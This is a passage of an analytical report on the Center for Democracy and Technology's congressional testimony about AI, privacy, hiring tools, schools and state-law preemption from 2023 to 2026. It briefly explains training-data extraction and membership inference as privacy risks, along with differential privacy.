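Buyers' trust in a tool also doesn't guarantee that it treats other people fairly. An employer wants a hiring tool that finds good staff cheaply and keeps the firm out of court. If rejected applicants never learn that software assessed them, the employer may be satisfied with a tool that treats them unfairly. Givens's argument therefore supports rules on testing and disclosure better than it supports civil rights protections, which people need even when those protections don't increase sales.

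### Catastrophic risk

Givens's view of the most serious risks shifted slightly during 2023. In her June testimony, she contrasted long-term risks to human existence with harms Congress could address immediately. In October, she named the biosecurity and national security risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, as a subject for legislation. CDT was due to take part in Britain's AI Safety Summit the following week, according to its *U.S. Newsletter*.

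The risks were still a small part of her case. They took up half a sentence, and she proposed no particular measure against them. Max Tegmark, who also took part in the innovation forum, led the Future of Life Institute. That spring, the institute had asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months.

Givens also grouped frontier models with laws for specific sectors and uses, where they fit poorly. Rules for banks or employers would not stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen. That risk would have fit better under her first request, for assessments by developers, provided that the assessments covered deliberate misuse as well as error and took place before release.

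### Personal data in training sets

On 8 November 2023, Jain told the forum on privacy and liability that Congress should move the work of protecting privacy from individuals to the companies that profit from their data. American privacy law relies mainly on notice and consent, in which a company publishes a policy and anyone who uses the service supposedly accepts it. People who object to a policy can usually only give up the service. Givens had criticized this system before a House subcommittee on 1 March 2023, citing Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor's 2008 estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

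Consent works even less well for training data. Developers collect much of it from websites or buy it from data brokers, companies that gather and sell personal information, so they may never deal with the people it describes. Jain added that asking everyone for consent could distort the data. If older people refused more often than younger people, for example, a model would learn less about them and might work less well for them.

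He was also concerned about what a model might reveal. A language model learns by adjusting its internal numbers to predict the next word in its training text. If a passage is distinctive or appears many times, the model can store it almost word for word, and a user who types the beginning may get the rest. In work that Jain later cited to the House, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names and telephone numbers. Those details had been on public web pages, but a model trained on private records can reveal them in the same way.

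A model can also reveal private information about a person without reproducing its training data. Jain's example was a system that recommends HIV treatments. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a few details about a person enters them into the model and examines its response. Models often respond more confidently to records they were trained on, so unusual confidence suggests that the person's record was in the training data. If all the patients in that data had HIV, the attacker has learned the person's diagnosis. The attack would reveal much less if the developer had also trained the model on people without HIV.

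One defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. During training, the developer caps the influence of each record and adds random noise. Suppose D and D′ are two data sets that differ by one person's record, M is the training method and S is any set of possible results. The method is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

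A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Studying the model can multiply the odds an attacker assigns to a person being in the data by at most e^ε. If the attacker starts with a 1% suspicion, an ε of 1 keeps it below about 2.7%, but an ε of 8 could let it rise to 97%. A company could therefore advertise differential privacy while guaranteeing almost nothing, much as Givens had feared with vague standards. Stronger protection requires more noise, which makes a model less accurate, often most of all for small groups.

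Jain did not ask Congress to require this method everywhere. He wanted developers to leave out especially sensitive data and sources full of identifying details, remove names and card numbers automatically, and attack their own models to see what data leaks. He suggested that Congress consider requiring such steps in fields like health and finance. In a footnote, he conceded that the removal tools work less well in minority languages and unusual formats.

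His broader remedy was data minimization, the rule that a company may collect and use only the personal data its service needs. *Testimony of Samir C. Jain* (2024), given to the House that April, supported the American Privacy Rights Act, a bill with such a rule. The bill would have required companies to show that their use of data was necessary and proportionate for something the person had requested, or for another purpose on a fixed list. This would have made it harder for companies to keep customers' records in case they proved useful for training AI. But the draft exempted publicly available information, which includes much of what developers take from the web. Jain did not mention that gap in his list of suggested improvements.

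### Who should pay for the harm?

Like Givens, Jain thought that existing laws already applied to AI, though some companies could argue that older civil rights and consumer laws had never covered businesses like theirs. Dividing the blame among several companies is harder. If a chatbot reveals someone's medical history, one company may have compiled the training data, another trained the model, a third built the chatbot and a fourth offered it to the public. The first might have prevented the leak by removing the record, the second by testing the model and the third by filtering the chatbot's answers.

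Jain proposed looking at what caused the harm and who was best placed to take reasonable steps against it. This is a sensible way to divide the cost, but it puts a heavy burden on the injured person, who, as Jain pointed out, may not even know that AI was involved. A law could let that person recover the full amount from any company at fault and leave the companies to divide the bill among themselves. Jain did not propose this, though he did want individuals to be able to sue under a privacy law. He told the House that regulators would never have the resources to pursue every case.

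### The roadmap of May 2024

The working group published its conclusions on 15 May 2024 in a 31-page roadmap, which left the Senate's committees to write the bills. The group addressed most of what CDT had asked for, but committed to some requests much more firmly than others.

| CDT's request | The roadmap's answer |
|---|---|
| Compulsory impact assessments | Encourages companies to test their systems; asks committees to work out when the law should require evaluation before release |
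| Information for the public and regulators | Wants regulators to have the information they need to enforce existing law; asks committees to consider public transparency rules |
| Protection against discrimination | Says existing civil rights law should apply to AI; asks committees to look for gaps |
| Comprehensive privacy law | Supports one, including data minimization and rules for data brokers |
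| Safer training data | Asks committees to explore ways to keep non-public personal data out of AI systems |
| Laws for high-risk uses | Suggests work on finance, housing, health care, deepfakes and other subjects |
| Action on frontier models | Suggests rules that depend on what a system can do; supports money for defence against AI-assisted weapons |
| Responsible government use | Says the government must test the AI it buys, and supports faster purchasing of systems that pass |
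| Research on testing | Supports money for NIST's testing work and the US AI Safety Institute |
| Clear liability | Asks committees to consider whether the law needs new standards |

The roadmap was most definite about money, calling for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. On binding rules, the working group mostly asked committees to "consider" or "explore" something. The roadmap said little about discrimination beyond acknowledging that "some have concerns" about disparate impact. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. The working group had more to suggest on frontier models than Givens had. Its suggestions included a way to decide when a system was dangerous enough to classify as secret.

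Givens said the roadmap "rightly acknowledges key risk areas", but that after a year of work Congress needed to act on them. She argued that investment in innovation was not enough without rules on privacy, civil rights, transparency and testing. She welcomed the start of work in committees but found it "slow and diffuse", and thought the real test was whether the four senators would help pass the protective parts of their plan.

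Other civil society groups were harsher. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, said the roadmap read as if Altman and technology lobbyists had written it. Chamber of Progress called it "a strong start". Givens's judgement seems fairer than Greer's, because the roadmap supported a privacy law with data minimization, which many technology companies had resisted. That support would have little effect, however, unless Congress passed such a law.

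### What became of the privacy bills

In her March 2023 testimony, Givens counted 31 congressional hearings on consumer privacy in five years. She had plenty of evidence of privacy problems. Data brokers were selling a list called "Consumers with Clinical Depression in the United States", and The Markup had found that trackers on 13 of 50 telehealth websites collected patients' answers to medical questions.

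Givens urged the subcommittee to revive the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which had lapsed after a committee approved it 53 to 2, according to Orrick's *House committees move forward on data privacy* (2023). CDT wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give individuals more scope to sue, but Givens called it "a reasonable middle ground". She did not discuss AI until the end of her testimony. By April 2024, Jain was presenting AI as one of the main reasons to pass a privacy law, because the demand for training data gave companies another motive to collect as much data as they could.

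Senior members of both parties backed the American Privacy Rights Act, the bill Jain supported, but the old argument about state laws continued. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The American Privacy Rights Act Puts People in Control of Their Data* promised that the bill would end the patchwork of state rules. TechNet, a network of technology executives, told the committee that the bill would add to the patchwork and encourage abusive lawsuits. In June 2024, a revised draft dropped the civil rights and algorithm provisions that Jain had praised. The committee then cancelled the session where it was due to vote on the bill, which lapsed at the end of the year.

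States kept passing their own laws. Butler (2025), of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told senators in July 2025 that 19 states had general privacy laws, and supporters of a new federal bill put the number at 22 a year later. *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that the bill, the SECURE Data Act, came from John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican. CDT was not among the four witnesses at the bill's hearing on 3 June 2026. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reported that supporters wanted a single national standard, while critics said the bill would weaken stronger state laws and favour large technology companies. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, told the hearing that America was competing with China to innovate and not with Europe to regulate. Givens had tried to dispel this opposition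 between innovation and regulation at the forum.

Children's bills moved further. Later that month, House negotiators announced a bipartisan agreement on internet safety that included privacy and data broker provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). On 1 September, a House subcommittee advanced a separate Republican bill after replacing a proposed ban on children's use of social media with a rule on parental consent for data, as Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026) reported. Jain had argued in 2024 that Congress should first protect everyone's data and then add rules for children. He had also warned that laws for children alone could lead services to check every user's age, and so to collect more personal data from adults. The parental consent rule also relies on people reading and consenting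 to privacy policies, a method CDT had spent three years asking Congress to abandon, although it gives that task to parents.

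## Work, schools and state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

While Congress argued about privacy, some states began to regulate AI. In 2024, Colorado passed one of the broadest laws. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, and to conduct impact assessments much like those Givens had asked Congress to require. In May 2025, before Colorado's law had taken effect, House Republicans tried to bar states from enforcing such laws for ten years.

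### The ten-year moratorium

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Under it, states could have kept enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud, but not most laws written specifically for AI. Congress had no AI law of its own to replace them.

Members argued about the ban at a subcommittee hearing on 21 May, a week after the full House Energy and Commerce Committee had approved it. The committee published the hearing record as *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). Gus Bilirakis, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, warned that heavy regulation could mean "the next great American company never makes it". Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers, but she thought the ban would give Congress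 one more reason to put off a national law. The House passed the budget bill the next day by 215 votes to 214.

One of the witnesses, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the case for a single national rule again that September, before a House Judiciary subcommittee. *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2025) argued that a company that sells the same product everywhere may find it easiest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so California and New York could end up setting policy for the whole country. It also made the familiar argument that compliance costs hurt small companies most. Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI bills before state legislatures, but most bills never pass, so the count is a poor guide to the rules companies will face. His better evidence was that some Democratic governors shared his worry. Jared Polis, who had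 signed Colorado's law, supported a moratorium, and Kathy Hochul of New York said that conflicting state rules were no "model for inspiring innovation", though she signed a state law on frontier models three months after the September hearing.

Thierer's argument is stronger for state rules on training AI models than for rules on how employers use AI. A developer can't easily train one frontier model for California and another for Texas, so a California rule on training also affects people in other states. But a Colorado rule requiring employers to tell applicants about hiring software mainly affects applicants in Colorado, and employers already deal with different state laws on wages, leave and discrimination.

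Thierer also pointed out that Congress had overridden state rules on airlines, railways and medical devices. But federal agencies regulate the safety of all three, while the moratorium would have removed state rules without adding federal ones. Thierer's own plan, unlike the moratorium, would have put NIST in charge of frontier model safety. It would have left states free to punish harmful uses of AI under general laws, but stopped them from requiring audits or impact assessments to prevent bias, which were Givens's main remedy.

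CDT argued that states had to act because Congress hadn't. After senators revised the moratorium to pressure states through federal broadband money, CDT and more than 140 other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that it would undermine civil rights and harm ordinary people, according to *CDT's Spotlight on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a newsletter. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Republican leaders considered adding a similar measure to the annual defence bill that autumn, but gave up in early December. Givens later told the House that Congress had rejected the moratorium "twice on a strong bipartisan basis". That fairly describes the Senate vote, but the second attempt never reached a vote.

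CDT opposed the moratorium mostly through letters and statements. It had no witness at the May hearing, where Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute spoke for the critics. CDT's newsletter lists testimony by Laperruque on police use of face recognition, without naming the body that heard it. Kate Ruane testified to the House in December on child-safety bills.

President Trump couldn't repeal state laws himself, but he then tried to do by executive order some of what Congress had refused to do. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that his order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off part of a broadband grant programme to states with "onerous" AI laws.

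### Four rules for employers

A month later, on 14 January 2026, Givens testified to the House Committee on Education and Workforce. She repeated her account of how hiring tools reproduce past patterns, including the example of the interview in German. She also discussed software that manages people after they are hired, which she had barely mentioned in 2023. Employers use it to track workers' movements, keystrokes and breaks, and how much empathy they seem to show to callers. Some use the results to set pay or start disciplinary action.

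Software that sets the pace of work can discriminate even when its measurements are accurate. A pregnant or disabled worker may do the job well but miss a target because they need more breaks than the colleagues it was based on. Givens also said that workers under such pressure face a much higher risk of injury, citing a magazine article by her colleague Ariana Aboulafia but giving no injury figures.

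Givens proposed four rules:

1. Employers may use AI in decisions about applicants and workers only if it clearly measures whether they can do, or are doing, the essential parts of the job.
2. They must tell people which decisions the tool affects, what data it analyses and how, and how to ask for a disability accommodation.
3. They must explain the basis for any decision that goes against someone.
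4. Independent auditors must assess a tool before an employer uses it and at intervals afterwards. The auditors would check whether it works, what risks it poses to civil rights, privacy and safety, and whether there are better alternatives.

The rule on job-related measurement would change the law most. Employers now have to prove that a test relates to the job only after someone shows that it disadvantages a protected group. An employer whose tool rejected people more or less at random might never have to prove this, because the tool would treat every group equally badly. Givens's rule would prohibit such a tool. As she worded it, though, the rule might also stop employers from using software to look for a skill that is helpful but not essential, such as a second language.

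The duty to explain decisions has a precedent in the United States, where lenders must already give reasons when they refuse credit. But an employer who buys a score from a vendor may not know what produced it, so the rule would work only if vendors had to supply reasons too. Givens did not say that they should. She insisted on independent auditors, a firmer position than in March 2023, when she had asked companies to assess their own systems. It is hard to keep auditors independent if the employer or vendor chooses and pays them.

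A 2023 case shows why notice matters. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) reached a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software had automatically rejected older applicants. One applicant discovered this by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview, but few rejected applicants would think to try that.

### What happened in New York

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. The law requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. Givens called the law "ineffectual" because companies have so much freedom to decide whether it applies to them.

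Her evidence came from *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues in which student investigators searched 391 employers' websites for the documents. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). In a footnote, Givens dates this to the first five months after the law's enactment, but she must mean enforcement, since the city had enacted it two years earlier.

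The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated hiring tools, and others may have used tools that the law doesn't cover. The city's rules apply only if the software's output replaces a human decision or counts for more than any other factor, so an employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several and publish nothing. The rest may have ignored the law. Outsiders can't tell these three cases apart, which is what the study's title refers to.

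Givens's criticism of the law is therefore right, even though the study can't measure how many employers broke it. An audit by New York's state comptroller in December 2025 supports her more directly. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17. The law also doesn't require an audit for disability or age bias, and an employer can keep using a tool that does badly in its audit. Givens's four rules would fix some of these problems, but a national law would need a clearer test of which tools it covered, or employers could avoid it in the same way.

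### The guidance that disappeared

Givens had wanted federal agencies to explain how existing employment law applied to AI. By 2024, the EEOC had published guidance on disability, race and sex discrimination, and the Labor Department had published advice on workers' wellbeing. The general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board had also warned employers against using monitoring to interfere with union organising. All of these documents disappeared from the agencies' websites in 2025.

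Removing the guidance didn't change the law, and workers can still sue. But small employers now have less help understanding their duties, and the government is less interested in enforcing some of them. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, the kind a biased hiring tool is most likely to cause.

The staff cuts Givens described were at the Education Department, which enforces pupils' privacy and civil rights. It had laid off so many lawyers that in December it tried to bring some back to work through a backlog of civil rights complaints. Even before the cuts, the department's inspector general had reported in 2018 that it was not properly enforcing the main student privacy law.

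### What the school survey measured

Most of Givens's evidence on schools came from a CDT survey of about 1,000 high-school students, 1,000 parents and 800 teachers, conducted between June and August 2025. In the previous school year, 85% of the teachers and 86% of the students had used AI, and half of the students had used it for schoolwork.

The most worrying figures need more careful reading. Givens reported that 42% of students said they or a friend had talked to AI to get mental health support. The same share had used it, or had a friend who had used it, as a companion, and 19% said the same of a romantic relationship. This doesn't mean that 42% of students had asked AI for mental health support. Suppose each student answers for four people, namely themselves and three friends, and that a share *p* of all students uses AI this way. If friends' habits are unrelated, the share who answer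 yes is

1 − (1 − p)⁴

If *p* were only 13%, this would be 42%. The real *p* is probably higher, because friends tend to have similar habits and don't tell each other everything. If students answered honestly, it is between a small minority and 42%. Even the lower figure would be a lot of teenagers, and only one teacher in ten had been told how to respond if a student's use of AI seemed harmful.

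The survey also found that 12% of students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone linked to their school, and 36% had heard of a deepfake of any kind. These figures measure how many students know or believe that this has happened around them, not how many images or victims there were. If one student in a school of 1,000 makes a fake picture and 120 others hear about it, 12% of the school can truthfully answer yes because of a single incident. Some of what students hear may also be false, and some victims tell nobody.

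In schools that used AI heavily, 21% of students had heard of a sexual deepfake. The subtitle of CDT's report, *Hand in Hand*, connected schools' "embrace of AI" to greater risks. But the survey can't show that schools' use of AI caused those risks, and students can make sexual deepfakes with apps that have nothing to do with lessons. Students who are interested in AI may notice both their teachers' use of it and any scandal involving it. Heavy use was also more common in cities and suburbs and among richer families, where students may have better phones and more access to image software.

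A causal link is more plausible for data breaches, which 23% of teachers reported, because every new product that holds students' records gives hackers another target. To test that link, researchers would have to follow schools before and after they adopted AI and compare them with similar schools that hadn't.

### What Givens wanted for schools

Givens's strongest evidence for new rules on schools was CDT's own review of more than 100 educational products that used AI, which found that their makers published little about how they had tested them. Givens wanted these companies to disclose what a product was for, how it protected privacy and what its limits were. K-12 Dive reported that she also wanted to know whether products drew on research about how children learn.

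She asked for training for teachers and students, school policies on sexual deepfakes, and privacy conditions on federal grants. Under her proposals, schools would have to consult parents about their use of AI, as federal agencies must already consult the public about theirs. She also wanted Congress to restore funding for a cybersecurity service that had helped schools, and to make sure the Education Department enforced the law.

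Two other concerns were the monitoring of students and the use of AI in special education. Nine in ten teachers said that their school used software to monitor what students did online, and a quarter of teachers at such schools knew of a student whom police or a school officer had contacted as a result. Among special education teachers, 57% had used AI to help write the plans that set out what support a disabled child will get, and 15% had used it to write a whole plan. Federal law requires each plan to fit the individual child, which an AI draft may well do if the teacher edits it but may not if the teacher accepts it whole.

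The other witnesses gave the committee little reason to reject these requests. Khan (2026), in *Written Testimony of Adeel Khan*, said his company, MagicSchool AI, served more than seven million educators, and he agreed that schools needed shared standards for AI tools. Chaya Nayak of OpenAI spoke mostly about teaching people to use AI at work. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas was the clearest opponent of CDT's position on state laws. He had written with Thierer in favour of preemption and called Colorado's law a cautionary tale.

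The chairman, Tim Walberg of Michigan, said the goal "should not be to rush into sweeping new rules and regulations", according to WSJM's *Walberg leads hearing on AI in Washington* (2026). Members often asked about skills. Glenn Thompson, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked how vocational courses were using AI, according to the Association for Career and Technical Education's post *House Holds Hearing on Building an AI Ready America* (2026). Khan replied that teachers who came from industry could use it to plan lessons. Alma Adams, a North Carolina Democrat, asked whether the country was building lasting routes into work or "simply chasing a technological gold rush", FABBS's *Congress Debates How to Build an AI-Ready America* (2026) reported.

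In February, Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, repeated a finding from the survey at a hearing on teacher training. House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Bonamici Opening Remarks at Subcommittee Hearing on AI* (2026) records her as saying that, according to Givens, a third of students had held personal conversations with AI. Givens had said "nearly one-third" and was referring to conversations on devices or platforms that schools provided.

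### Colorado retreats

In January, Givens had named Colorado's law as one of the more effective approaches to AI in employment, but it never took effect. The legislature delayed it, and then Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department went to court over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis signed a replacement. Companies must comply with it from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

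Colorado's new law relies mainly on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", which makes it a retreat by the standard of Givens's four rules. A notice tells applicants that software will assess them, but without testing they can't find out whether it works. Supporters could call the law a refinement, as PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) did, describing it as concerned with the results of AI systems more than with the technology. Business groups resisted even this weaker law, asking the state's attorney general in October to reconsider his draft rules and give them more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

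Federal officials continued to attack Colorado's old law after the state repealed it. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that the proposal named the Colorado law. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to override state law. The courts would have to decide, and a policy statement doesn't bind them, but it could still discourage other states from passing laws they would have to defend in court.

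On 30 September, by contrast, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to leave decisions on discipline and firing to AI alone, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Earlier that month he had signed a law to register AI auditors, which could help with oversight of the auditors themselves. By autumn, workers in California had some of the protection that Givens had asked Congress to give everyone.

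### Preemption after the midterms

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Trahan, who had called the 2025 moratorium a giveaway to technology companies, then worked on a compromise with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Their draft would have overridden some state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. They later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the companies that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws.

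Congress did not pass it, or any other broad AI law, that autumn. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, Lau and colleagues reported. One objection is usually enough to stop a bill on the Senate's fastest route, so this doesn't show that a majority opposed them. The same month, the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump that included outside auditors. The accord went further than the self-certification Givens had warned against, but it was not an enforceable law.

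Democrats won the House in November. In the discussion *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy* (Hendrix, 2026), Givens said that voters felt neither the economy nor the government was working for them. They kept hearing that AI would transform the country, she said, while "lawmakers sit idly by". She expected members of Congress to talk more about how technology affected people's daily lives and the cost of living. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen also saw an opening for regulation, but said the previous one, after ChatGPT appeared, had lasted about six months. The new House can pass bills that the old one would not, but Trump can veto them.

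On 19 November, Trahan proposed that the FRONTIER Act set only a minimum, so that states could keep stronger laws. This would address much of CDT's objection to preemption but little of Thierer's, since companies would still face different rules in different states. If Congress kept the original wording and courts read "developer" to include companies that make hiring software, a state could require an employer to audit a tool but could not impose a new audit requirement on the vendor, which is often the only company able to examine the model.
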